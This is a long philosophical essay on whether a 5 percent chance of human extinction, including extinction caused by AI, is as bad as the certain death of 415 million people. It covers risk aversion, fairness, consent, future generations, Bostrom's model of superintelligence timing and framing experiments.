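The coin toss that picks one victim gives both people the same risk and rules out a double death, so it satisfies both preferences that Keeney found to conflict. The lottery for 415 million victims does the same on a larger scale.

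With billions of people, independent risks have almost the same result as the lottery. If each of 8.3 billion people faced an independent 5 percent risk of death, the number of deaths would almost certainly be within about 60,000 of 415 million. Equal individual risks create a threat of extinction only when a common cause could kill everyone together.

Keeney's conflict therefore applies to planners who consider only the number of deaths. Such a planner treats a named victim and one picked by a coin toss as equivalent, and can favour equal risks only by favouring gambles. Somebody who values equal treatment for its own sake can prefer the coin toss to the named victim and still dislike the prospect in which both live or both die. Keeney and Robert Winkler's 1985 paper, *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, allows for this with a model that includes the fairness of the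 process and of the resulting deaths as well as the number of lives lost.

### Giving the worst case more weight

A person can accept that every death counts the same and still reject premise 3. Many people would turn down a gamble with a slightly better average result because they care more about avoiding the worst outcome. Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity* compares two possible sites for a bird reserve. One is certain to gain 10 species, and the other has a 60 percent chance of gaining 20 and a 40 percent chance of gaining none. The expected gain at the risky site is 12 species, yet choosing the safe one doesn't seem unreasonable.

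The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory on which such caution is rational. Instead of multiplying by the probability *p* of getting the better outcome, a person multiplies by a function *r*(*p*) that expresses their attitude to risk. For two possible outcomes, the value of a gamble is

$$\text{worse outcome}+r(p)\times(\text{better outcome}-\text{worse outcome}).$$

If *r*(*p*) is *p* squared, the risky reserve is worth only 0.36 × 20 = 7.2 species. In the extinction gamble, the better outcome has a probability of 0.95, which squares to 0.9025 and leaves a weight of 0.0975 on extinction. The gamble is therefore as bad as the certain death of 9.75 percent of people, or 809 million, and about twice as bad as the certain loss of 415 million.

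The weight of 9.75 percent is close to the 11 percent that Tversky and Kahneman inferred from their students' choices, but Buchak isn't describing a bias. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* explains that on her account, a risk attitude reflects a person's own judgement about how to pursue their goals under uncertainty. Two reasonable people could therefore agree on every fact and every value and still disagree about how bad the gamble is. Buchak has also argued that moral decisions call for a high degree of caution by default, which would make the gamble worse than the certain loss for everyone. (Caution can have very different effects once future people count. *Should longtermists recommend hastening* argues that it may even favour an early extinction, because the future might be miserable.)

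The equal-risk argument provides a reply. Suppose every person is as cautious about their own life as in this example. They then treat their own 5 percent chance of death as 9.75 percent under both the lottery and the threat of extinction, so they remain indifferent between the two. The gamble looks about twice as bad only to a planner who treats humanity as a single player. The ex ante Pareto principle concerns whether a planner may be more cautious on people's behalf than they are themselves.

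According to Stefánsson, people usually defend expected utility on two grounds. The first is that someone who maximises it can expect to do better in the long run. This is a poor defence when the gamble risks extinction, because there is no long run after extinction. The second is that expected utility follows from axioms of rational preference. Buchak rejects one of those axioms, so anyone who uses this defence has to argue for that axiom directly.

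If only people alive today count, repeating the choice does not make the gamble worse than the lottery in expected losses. *On extinction risk over time and AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that humanity has to refuse risks of extinction from now on, because it will almost certainly die out if it keeps accepting them. At 5 percent each, 14 such gambles make extinction more likely than not. But an expected 49 percent of people alive today survive the 14 gambles, the same share as survive 14 rounds of the lottery. A population can recover after a certain loss but not after extinction, though this difference again concerns people who are not yet born.

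The post's conclusion doesn't quite follow either. If each gamble were half as risky as the one before, starting at 5 percent, humanity would have about a 90 percent chance of surviving all of them. One commenter similarly argues that an AI laboratory that accepts a 10 percent risk may hope that success will make the world safe from later risks, in which case its gamble isn't part of an endless series.

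### Fairness after the draw

Some philosophers and economists think the certain loss is worse than the gamble because it is less fair. They judge fairness by what finally happens to people instead of by the chances people had beforehand.

*Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, 2012) describes two ten-year-old boys, Adam and Bill, who will soon go blind unless a stranger called Teresa helps them. She has two medicines to choose from and must give both boys the same one. The first leaves each boy with considerably impaired sight and a well-being of 0.8. The second leaves one boy with perfect sight and a well-being of 1, and the other with a severe impairment and a well-being of 0.65, but nobody can tell in advance which boy will have which outcome. The second medicine gives each boy an expected well-being of 0.825, so a guardian thinking only of Adam, or only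 of Bill, would choose it.

Teresa thinks it is better for both boys to have 0.8 than for one to have 1 and the other 0.65. She doesn't know which boy would get 0.65, but she knows her judgement would be the same either way. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose the first medicine now, even though the second gives each boy better prospects. If people know they would make the same choice whatever full information revealed, they should make that choice now.

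This weakens the argument from equal individual risks. Under the lottery, everyone has a 5 percent chance of dying only because nobody knows who the victims will be. With full information, 415 million people would be certain to die and everyone else would be safe. Under the threat of extinction, full information would show that either everybody dies or nobody does, so people's interests would still coincide.

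Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that their principle has no force when everyone's fate is perfectly correlated. It also can't rank the gamble against the lottery, because someone with full information would prefer the gamble in the 95 percent of cases in which nobody dies and the lottery in the other 5 percent. So their argument removes one reason for calling the two prospects equal without showing which is worse.

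Fleurbaey's own method does rank the certain loss and the gamble. For each possible outcome, he finds the level of well-being that would be equally good if everyone had it, and then takes the expected value of those levels. A simple version gives survivors a well-being of 1 and victims 0, averages the square roots and squares the result, which penalises inequality. If 5 percent of people die, the result is 0.95 squared, or 0.9025. If nobody dies it is 1, and if everybody dies it is 0, so a 5 percent chance that everybody dies has an expected value of 0.95. The certain loss lowers the value by 0.0975 and the gamble by 0.05, which makes the gamble about half as bad.

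In the two-person table, the coin toss that picks one victim scores 0.25 by the same method, independent risks score 0.375, and living or dying together scores 0.5. Fleurbaey finds it intuitive that a hazard certain to kill someone is less acceptable than one that may kill nobody. For a given number of expected deaths, a hazard that kills everyone or no one gives the best chance that nobody dies.

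His method favours the gamble because of the 95 percent chance that everyone lives, not because everyone would be equal in death. It ranks extinction itself far below the death of 5 percent of people. He also considers the objection that a society should avoid widespread catastrophe above all else. He calls its appeal an illusion, arguing that it attracts people only because they worry that a catastrophe for one generation would endanger the next. That reply is fairly persuasive when only people alive today count, but it would be much less persuasive as advice about actual extinction, which would prevent all later generations from existing.

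Fleurbaey's calculation makes the certain loss look worse, while Buchak's theory makes the gamble look worse. In these two examples the effects cancel exactly, so a planner who accepted both the square roots and the squared probability would find the two options equally bad. Other functions would give different results. Anyone who argues from caution that the gamble is worse should also consider whether the certain loss is unfair.

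Another dispute is whether having had a chance matters. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond argued that tossing a coin for a prize is better than handing it to one person, although one person ends up with it either way. On that view, a lottery to decide who dies is fairer than choosing the victims in advance. But an equal chance of survival doesn't help the people who lose the draw, so it can reduce the unfairness without removing it.

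### Victims with names

Suppose the lottery has already taken place and the list of 415 million names is in a sealed envelope. Everyone still has a 5 percent chance of being on it. Once somebody opens the envelope, the victims face certain death and everyone else is safe, but the number of deaths hasn't changed.

Contractualists have to decide whether this matters. In their view, an action is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permits it, and they compare individual complaints instead of adding them up. In *Contractualism and social risk*, Johann Frick (2015) defends an ex ante version, in which complaints depend on the prospects people face beforehand. On this version, everyone's complaint about the lottery is as strong as their complaint about a 5 percent chance of extinction while the envelope is sealed, but once it is opened, the people on the list have a much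 stronger complaint than anyone facing the extinction risk.

Taken alone, this reasoning could favour saving one named person from certain death over removing a 5 percent risk to everybody, because no single person's complaint about the risk is as strong as the named person's complaint about dying. Tomi Francis objects that the ex ante view gives implausible priority to identified victims, and argues that people should sometimes prevent a small risk of serious harm to a great many people rather than certain harm to a few. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, similarly objects that such views give moral importance to irrelevant information about who the victims are.

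One alternative, the ex post view, is to judge complaints by what happens in the end. In *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, Zameska gives priority to standpoints that are known to belong to actual people. By that standard, preventing the certain loss would come first, because the lottery is certain to have victims, even before anyone knows their names, while the gamble will probably have none. Francis rejects the ex post view as well, arguing that it fails to respect the separateness of persons. Suikkanen tries to combine the two approaches by counting both the harm people actually suffer and the risks they live with.

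The claim that everyone's risk is 5 percent depends on how people are described. Maria may have a 5 percent chance of dying while "the first person on the list" is certain to die, even if Maria is that person. Anna Mahtani argues in *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* that the ex ante Pareto principle is not completely defined, and that one way of completing it turns it into a version of utilitarianism. So the observation that everyone faces the same risk isn't quite as neutral a starting point as it looks.

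### Risks that nobody agreed to

Jacob Coxon accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, presumably in part because those people had not consented. On some views of rights, exposing a person to a serious risk of death without their consent wrongs them even if they come to no harm. Someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger with a twenty-chamber revolver acts wrongly even if the gun doesn't fire. Yet the expected number of deaths is only 0.05, much lower than for many large construction projects that people consider acceptable.

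A strict rule against putting people at risk without their permission would forbid almost everything. Every driver, for example, puts pedestrians at some risk without having asked them all. A common defense of such risks is that they are tiny, that the people who bear them also benefit from living in a society with cars, and that victims can be compensated. A 5 percent chance of extinction is not tiny, and nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. The remaining defense is that the people at risk might also benefit, which a count of deaths does not include.

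But the lack of consent doesn't clearly make the gamble worse than the certain loss. A company that held the lottery would also expose 8.3 billion people to a 5 percent chance of death without asking them, and it would know that it was going to kill 415 million. Most people would call that mass murder, and would call the gamble something closer to reckless endangerment. The lottery is easier to justify in one respect, because its organisers could restrict it to volunteers. Nobody can restrict a risk of extinction to volunteers, so even a large majority in favour of taking it would be consenting on behalf of everyone who had refused.

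If the same 5 percent chance came from an asteroid, the expected number of deaths would be the same, but the objection about consent would not apply because nobody would be imposing the risk. Consent therefore matters mainly for what people may do to one another, and less for how bad a danger is. A critic of the AI companies can fully accept that a 5 percent chance of extinction is equivalent to a certain loss of 5 percent of people, and still deny that any calculation of expected deaths could make it permissible for a company to take the risk.

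## Future generations and possible benefits: what the count of deaths leaves out

The figure of 415 million expected deaths counts only people who are alive today. In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that such a count misses most of what makes extinction bad. He asked readers to compare three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population.
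3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the bigger difference between peace and the first war, as many participants in later experiments did. At today's population, that war would kill 8.2 billion people, and extinction would kill only 83 million more. But Parfit thought that losing the last 1 percent would be by far the greater loss. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so almost all of human history may still lie ahead. A small group of survivors could eventually rebuild and have that future, which extinction would rule out.

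In *All vs Most* (2012), the blogger Jeff Kaufman applies the same reasoning to real threats. He finds plagues and bioterrorism really worrying, but takes some comfort in the thought that they are very unlikely to kill everyone.

### A thousand later generations

Suppose that 1,000 more generations of today's size will live if humanity avoids extinction, which would take roughly 30,000 years, and that each of those lives counts as much as a life today. The expected loss from a 5 percent chance of extinction is then

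$$0.05\times(8.3\ \text{billion}+1{,}000\times 8.3\ \text{billion})\approx 415\ \text{billion lives}.$$

Even when future generations are counted, the certain death of 415 million people means the loss of only those 415 million lives, provided that humanity recovers and later generations are as large as they would have been. The world's population currently grows by roughly 70 million a year, so it would regain its old size in about six years. Counted this way, a 5 percent chance of extinction is about a thousand times as bad as the certain loss, and a 1 in 20,000 chance would be equally bad. A 5 percent chance would also be about 50 times as bad as the certain death of nearly everyone alive, as long as the survivors rebuilt.

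Someone who accepts this result can still multiply losses by probabilities. They only have to give up the premise that how bad an outcome is depends solely on how many people die.

People who worry about AI often count the loss of future generations too. In online arguments, some have claimed that even a 0.01 percent p(doom) should alarm everyone. A typical mammal species lasts for about 10,000 human lifetimes, so by their reckoning a 0.01 percent chance of extinction is at least as bad as the certain death of almost everybody now alive. The philosophers Peter Singer and Nick Beckstead, writing with Matthew Wage, similarly held that the absence of future generations would be worse than the billions of painful deaths extinction would involve.

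### Extinction and the deaths it involves

In 2025 the philosopher Émile Torres published a classification of views about human extinction. Torres separates *going extinct*, the process in which people die, from *being extinct*, the state afterwards when no people exist. On an "equivalence view", extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in going extinct. On a "further-loss view", being extinct is an additional loss. On a "pro-extinctionist view", being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, although nearly everyone who holds such a view condemns mass killing as a way to bring it about.

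Torres's equivalence view concerns why extinction is bad and doesn't involve probabilities, so it is a different claim from the expected-loss equivalence. But anyone who defends the expected-loss equivalence will normally need Torres's view too, because if extinction involves any loss beyond the deaths themselves, a 5 percent chance of it is worse than the certain death of 415 million people.

The views disagree about a case in which everybody freely decides not to have children and humanity dies out over 120 years. Nobody dies early, so on an equivalence view nothing bad has happened. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that such a choice would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

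Torres holds a qualified equivalence view and still considers extinction by AI unimaginably terrible because it would kill more than 8 billion people. Torres also suggests that dying out could cause a kind of suffering that other disasters don't, because people couldn't comfort each other, as they usually do, with the thought that it isn't the end of the world. If that is right, even an equivalence theorist should think a 5 percent chance of extinction somewhat worse than a certain loss of 5 percent of people, at least if people would see the end coming.

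Extinction would also cause losses that may not depend on how many people are never born. Some philosophers regret that it would leave science unfinished, or end music, friendship and everything else that people value and want to last. Someone who thinks mainly of these losses might consider extinction two or ten times as bad as the deaths alone, without any calculation about 1,000 future generations.

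For extinction by AI, the size of the further loss also depends on who counts as human. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants with comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. By that definition, if an AI killed every living person and then flourished for a million years, humanity might not have gone extinct. There would still be 8.3 billion deaths, but the AI's own future could make up for some or all of the lost future lives. That depends on whether such an AI would have experiences, or anything else that matters morally, which nobody knows.

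### Person-affecting views

Many people hold an equivalence view because they accept a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist in any case. People who are never born don't miss anything. Most couples who decide not to have children don't think they have wronged anyone, and a person-affecting view explains why they haven't.

Parfit's best-known objection to narrow person-affecting principles concerns choices that affect who will be born. Suppose a government chooses a cheap policy that will kill many people two centuries from now. The policy also changes who meets whom and when they conceive children, so the people it kills would never have existed under the more expensive policy. The cheap policy is therefore not worse for any of them. In a lecture published on the Effective Altruism Forum, Parfit said that narrow person-affecting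 principles imply that such a choice could not be wrong, and that this implication is clearly false. He thought the deaths would be just as bad as if the policy had been worse for particular people.

This is a strong objection, but it doesn't show that extinction involves a further loss, because there are future people under both of the government's policies. One can believe that whoever comes to exist should have a good life without believing that anybody needs to exist. A more direct problem for person-affecting views is that nearly everyone thinks it wrong to create a child who will suffer terribly, even though that child would not otherwise exist. If a possible person's misery is a reason against creating them, defenders of these views have to explain why the person's happiness isn't a reason in favour.

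Even on a person-affecting view, 8.3 billion may not be quite the right number. If the catastrophe came ten years from now, it would also kill more than a billion people born in the meantime, and several hundred million people alive today would already have died of other causes.

### Whether the future will be long or good

Parfit's billion years is only a limit set by the planet. Other catastrophes could end humanity long before then. Suppose that each later generation faces its own chance *r* of extinction. The expected number of later generations is then

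$$(1-r)+(1-r)^2+(1-r)^3+\dots=\frac{1-r}{r}.$$

| Chance of extinction in each later generation | Expected later generations | Expected lives lost from a 5% chance now | Compared with 415 million certain deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 8.3 billion | 20 times |
| 1% | 99 | 41.5 billion | 100 times |
| 0.1% | 999 | 415 billion | 1,000 times |

The philosopher David Thorstad has argued along these lines that people who think the risks will stay high have less reason to value removing any one of them. A person who puts the risk from AI at 5 percent and still expects 1,000 more generations has to believe that those generations will be about fifty times safer than this one. Some people do believe that, usually because they expect a well-behaved superintelligence to protect humanity from everything else. Doubts about the length of the future can greatly shrink the multiplier, but even in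 the table's most pessimistic row the gamble is 20 times as bad as the certain loss.

Doubts about whether the future will be good can do more to weaken the claim that the loss of future generations makes extinction worse. If the average later life were bad for the person living it, extinction would prevent harm as well as cause it. With 1,000 generations, the average later life would need to be only a thousandth as bad as a life today is good for the harm prevented to equal the harm caused. Pessimists can point to the roughly 700 million people who live in extreme poverty, or agree with Arthur Schopenhauer that it would have been better if the Earth had been as lifeless as the moon.

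Most people seem glad to be alive, which is a reasonable argument against Schopenhauer's pessimism about life but weak evidence about what life will be like in 20,000 years. The claim that extinction is a thousand times as bad as the deaths it involves depends heavily on a guess that the distant future will go well.

### When huge stakes meet tiny probabilities

If future lives count, even a minute change in the risk of extinction can seem to matter more than anything else. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, quotes a striking example from a 2013 paper by Nick Bostrom. Bostrom claimed that reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. He had assumed that the future could contain 10<sup>16</sup> lives:

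$$10^{16}\times 10^{-8}=10^{8}=100\times 1\ \text{million}.$$

Häggström wrote in 2016 that he felt extremely uneasy about the prospect of politicians taking this claim literally as a guide to policy.

Bostrom had himself shown how such reasoning can go wrong in "Pascal's Mugging", a dialogue from 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, and promises in return to use magic powers to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger will do this, so his expected gain is 100 happy days. The money in his wallet is worth only about one happy day to him, so he hands it over. If Pascal had thought the chance was lower, the mugger could have made up for it by promising more days.

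The philosopher Bradley Monton concluded in 2019 that people should not maximise expected utility in such cases, since those who do will needlessly end up poor. He recommends treating very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. The naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon had already suggested a threshold of 1 in 10,000 in the eighteenth century. He chose it because it was roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within the next day, a risk that men of that age don't worry about.

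Such a threshold is awkward to apply because the result depends on how one divides the risk. A 5 percent chance of extinction by 2100 is about 1 in 530,000 a day. Someone who applied Buffon's threshold to each day separately would ignore the risk every day until 2100.

Hayden Wilkinson defends the opposite view in his 2022 paper "In Defense of Fanaticism". His argument starts with a good outcome that is certain. Exchanging it for a slightly smaller chance of something vastly better seems to be an improvement, and so does making the same kind of exchange again. After enough exchanges, one has a tiny chance of something enormously good, and if every exchange was an improvement, this must be better than the certain outcome. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say either that at some step a slight drop in probability outweighs any increase in the value of the outcome, however large, or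 that a series of improvements can leave one worse off. Both alternatives are hard to believe, but it is also hard to believe that one should hand over the wallet.

We can decide whether a 5 percent chance of extinction matters without settling this dispute. Five percent is 500 times Buffon's threshold, and people buy insurance and wear seat belts because of much smaller chances. Even the superforecasters' 0.38 percent is 38 times the threshold. Only someone whose estimate was far lower, such as the college graduates' 1 in 30 million, could use the threshold to dismiss extinction by AI.

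The objection is stronger against claims about what one person can achieve. A researcher who gives up a career for a 1 in 100 million chance of preventing extinction is in a position a little like Pascal's. The objection is also stronger against the largest estimates of the future population, such as 10<sup>58</sup> people living in computer simulations, because nearly all of the expected value then comes from a scenario that may itself be very improbable. Assuming a thousand generations of ordinary people on Earth is much less speculative.

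### Risky surgery for a fatal condition

An expected-loss calculation also leaves out the possible benefits of taking the risk. An asteroid with a 5 percent chance of wiping out humanity has no benefits. A superintelligence with the same chance of doing so might also cure diseases and slow or reverse ageing. Those benefits could make the risk worth accepting, even though extinction would be just as bad.

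Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out when launching superintelligence would be in the interest of people alive today, leaving aside anyone born later. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. The patient may die in surgery but will certainly die of the disease without it. Bostrom thinks this comparison is better than Russian roulette, which critics often accuse AI companies of playing with humanity. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of his earlier book *Superintelligence*, he had already noted there that a person-affecting perspective favours speed.

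His simplest model compares an immediate launch with no launch at all. The average person alive today can expect about 40 more years. If medicine kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07 percent of people would die each year, mostly from accidents and violence, and the average person would live another 1,400 years or so. If *x* is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

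$$(1-x)\times 1{,}400>40,\qquad\text{so that}\qquad x<97\%.$$

With a 5 percent risk, the average person could expect 1,330 more years instead of 40.

The 97 percent threshold depends on the extravagant figure of 1,400 years, but a much smaller gain would make up for a 5 percent risk. That risk takes an average of two years from each person (0.05 × 40), so success would have to give the survivors only about 2.1 extra years each. If success gave them 20 extra years, taking any risk below 33 percent would still raise life expectancy. A 5 percent risk also remains acceptable if people care less about the distant future. When each later year counts 3 percent less than the year before, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 to about 44 percent.

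But refusing a launch today doesn't have to mean refusing it forever. A patient can also wait for a better surgeon. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the delay that maximises life expectancy for different starting risks and rates of progress in AI safety:

| Yearly reduction in the remaining risk | Starting at 5% | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay |
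| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

People who die while waiting lose the same long life as people killed by a failed launch. Another year of delay is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces the risk enough to make up for the deaths during that year. In Bostrom's model, when the risk is 5 percent, another year of delay has to cut it by about 2.3 percentage points.

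This figure seems too high. Bostrom assumes that 1 person in 40 dies each year, which gives the right average lifespan but would mean about 207 million deaths in the first year. By his own count, 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.75 percent of the population. The model therefore overstates the deaths from a short delay more than threefold. At the real death rate, delaying another year would be worthwhile if it cut a 5 percent risk by about 0.6 percentage points.

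More elaborate versions of the model account for safety research speeding up once the system exists and people can study it. In these versions, Bostrom often finds it best to develop the technology quickly, then pause for a few months or years before releasing it fully. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, for example by driving the work into secret military programmes.

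### Häggström's criticism and the assumptions that matter

Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have influenced him most, was shocked by the paper. He complains that Bostrom can always answer critics by saying that he was only exploring the person-affecting view, and thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing that analysis first. He also notes that people want things besides their own well-being. Häggström himself cares about future generations, but the model has no place for that preference. He guesses that the average person would think it insane to accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to the age of 1,000. Bostrom also never mentions consent, and Häggström thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds a superintelligence.

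In the LessWrong discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom says he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one component of a more complicated ethics, and that it is worth finding out what each component implies. This is a sensible approach, but a result about one component isn't enough to decide when to launch a superintelligence.

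Häggström's claim about the average person is a guess. It may be right, but at least one of his readers said they would accept the 1 percent. Bostrom allows for some caution about gambling with one's life, acknowledging that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. He also considers the view that a life is complete at about 70 and that later years add little. That view would favour much longer delays, because the young would have more to lose and less to gain. He rejects it, partly because many people over 80 place a high value on staying alive. In one study of hospital patients of that age, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

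The simple model also shares a problem with the expected-loss equivalence. Suppose a superintelligence were certain to kill 97 percent of people and let the other 3 percent live for 1,400 years. The average remaining life would be 42 years, which is more than 40, so the launch would pass the model's test, just as one with a 97 percent risk of extinction would. Hardly anyone would accept this. The calculation shows only when a launch stops raising life expectancy. Bostrom's later models add some priority for the worst off, which tends to favour an earlier launch because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose.

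The most important assumption is that later generations don't count. Suppose that waiting until everyone now alive has died would eliminate the 5 percent risk. Launching now would give 8.3 billion people an average of 1,290 extra years each, or 10.7 trillion years in total, but it would carry a 5 percent chance of preventing every later generation. If each generation has 8.3 billion people who live 73 years, the expected loss is about 30 billion years per generation, so about 350 later generations would outweigh the benefit. If success gave people alive today only 20 extra years, five later generations would be enough.

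Counting future generations doesn't justify delaying AGI forever, since something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. Binder's 2021 paper *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* models this trade-off, and Charles Jones and other economists have studied related ones. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept an AI risk of a few percent. On his model, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it reduces the AI risk by more than the chance that another disaster ends humanity that year. If that chance is 0.1 percent, people should wait until another year of safety work would cut the AI risk by only about 0.1 percentage points. Those who care only about people alive today should stop waiting much sooner.

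### Seven years of ordinary deaths

At 170,000 deaths a day, 415 million people die in a little under seven years. If a superintelligence really would prevent nearly all deaths, launching it seven years late would lead to about as many deaths as a 5 percent chance of extinction would on average. This helps to explain why Bostrom thinks delay does so much harm.

The sudden death of 415 million people could still be worse than seven normal years of deaths, because many of the people who die in a normal year are old and have few years left. Victims chosen by a worldwide lottery would lose about 40 years each, or 16.6 billion years in total, and their deaths would come on top of the normal ones. The comparison with delay also assumes that the superintelligence would work as hoped, and almost immediately, but new treatments would take time to test and to reach most of the world.

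By the same measure, extinction equals about 134 years of ordinary deaths, and nearly everyone now alive will die within that time anyway. Extinction this year would therefore not increase the eventual number of deaths among people alive today. It would shorten their lives by an average of 40 years, and nobody would be born to replace them.

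## Experiments on choosing between certain deaths and a chance of many

Whether a 5 percent chance of extinction is as bad as the certain death of 5 percent of people is a moral question, but psychologists can study how people choose in similar trade-offs. In the best-known experiment, reported in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman told students at two North American universities that experts expected an unusual disease to kill 600 Americans, and asked them to choose between two programmes to fight it.

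### The disease problem

One group of 152 students read about two programmes described in terms of lives saved. The first would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would.

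The expected number of deaths is 400 in every case, but 72 percent of the first group chose the certain outcome, compared with 22 percent of the second. If the two groups were alike, the wording alone would have changed the choice of at least half the students.

Other researchers have repeated the experiment many times and usually find a smaller effect. An earlier Many Labs project collected answers from 6,344 people in 36 samples. In the spring of 2020, during a real epidemic, researchers put the problem to people in dozens of countries. Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, analysed 88,181 of those answers and found a larger effect than Many Labs had, especially among people who felt stressed or worried about the virus. The table takes its 2020 percentages from *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological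 and behavioural consequences* and its figures for two online panels from *Online panels in social science research*.

| Who answered | Chose the certain outcome, lives-saved wording | Chose the certain outcome, deaths wording |
|---|---|---|
| Students, 1981 | 72% | 22% |
| Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk | 74% | 41% |
| A broader online panel | 64% | 37% |
| International survey, 2020 | 66% | 37% |

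Part of the framing effect may come from incomplete descriptions. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, so some readers may hope that a few of them survive too. Michael DeKay and a colleague reported in 2024 that such incomplete descriptions explain some of the effect. The title of DeKay's 2026 follow-up, *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, indicates that they don't explain all of it.

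Most versions of the problem also force people to choose one option. Someone who believes that equal expected deaths are equally bad should have no preference, but can't say so. The percentages therefore don't measure how many people hold that belief.

Another question in the 1981 paper is more informative because the expected deaths differ. Most people preferred an 80 percent chance of losing 100 lives to a sure loss of 75, although the gamble has 80 expected deaths. When the researchers divided both probabilities by ten, most people instead preferred a 10 percent chance of losing 75 lives to an 8 percent chance of losing 100. Someone who only wanted to minimise expected deaths would have chosen the sure loss in the first question.

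In a further version, there was a 10 percent chance that a particular virus carried the disease, and lives were at risk only if it did. In that case, the options were again a sure loss of 75 lives or an 80 percent chance of losing 100. People answered as though the virus were certainly present. People who hear a conditional forecast of extinction might likewise overlook how likely the condition is.

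### Why a 5 percent chance is different

In the disease problem, disaster is more likely than not. The formula that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to students' choices in 1992 gives very different results for likely and unlikely losses. If *w*(*p*) is the decision weight of a probability *p*, and the badness of a loss grows as its size to the power 0.88, then for a certain loss with the same expected number of deaths

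$$\frac{\text{badness of the gamble}}{\text{badness of the certain loss}}=w(p)\times\left(\frac{1}{p}\right)^{0.88}.$$

A two-in-three chance has a weight of about 0.56. Losing 600 people is 1.5 times the loss of 400 but feels about 1.43 times as bad. The gamble is therefore about 0.8 times as bad as the certain deaths (0.56 × 1.43), which fits the majority's choice of the gamble when the options were worded as deaths. A 5 percent chance has a weight of about 0.11, and losing everyone feels about 14 times as bad as losing 5 percent of people, so that gamble is about 1.6 times as bad as the certain loss.

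| Chance that everyone at risk dies | Badness of the gamble compared with the certain loss |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3 times |
| 5% | 1.6 times |
| 10% | 1.3 times |
| 25% | about the same |
| 50% | 0.84 times |
| 67% (the disease problem) | 0.81 times |

The same person could therefore gamble with 600 lives in the disease problem and refuse to take a 5 percent risk with all of humanity, without any special concern about extinction. The change in wording might not matter much either. According to *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023), the 1992 version of the theory predicts that people avoid risk when a loss is unlikely or a gain is likely. A 5 percent chance that everyone dies is an unlikely loss, and a 95 percent chance of saving everyone is a likely gain, so the theory predicts that most people would choose the certain loss under both wordings.

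These calculations take a theory that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to small sums of money and apply it to deaths. Nobody knows the right power for billions of lives, and choices in the disease problem can't determine it. With the same decision weights, the gamble in that problem looks better than the certain deaths at any power below about 1.4, while the 5 percent chance of extinction looks worse than the certain loss at any power above about 0.73. Someone who thinks each additional death is worse than the last could therefore still choose the gamble in the disease problem.

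The theory also describes a typical person at best. Taken literally, it predicts that everyone in the 1981 experiment would choose the certain outcome under one wording and the gamble under the other, but about a quarter of the students did not do so. Kühberger cites a 2023 comparison of four models in which a mixture of the models fitted most people's choices better than any single model did.

### One large accident or many small ones

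Research on accidents tests catastrophe aversion more directly. In the early 1980s, many analysts wanted to measure the social cost of an accident by raising the number of deaths to a power above 1, because they considered one large accident worse than many small ones with the same total deaths. Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reviewed the evidence in 1984 in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* and concluded that it didn't justify using this power or any other function of the number of deaths.

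Their main reason was that people treat an accident as a sign of what may happen next. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania killed nobody at the time but badly damaged the American nuclear industry, because it made people think worse accidents were likely. A train crash that kills dozens may have much less effect if its cause is familiar.

If people dislike large accidents mainly for what they signal about the future, that is a reason to think a certain loss of 5 percent of people is worse than a 5 percent chance of extinction. The sudden death of 415 million people would be a terrifying sign for the survivors, while extinction would leave nobody to be frightened.

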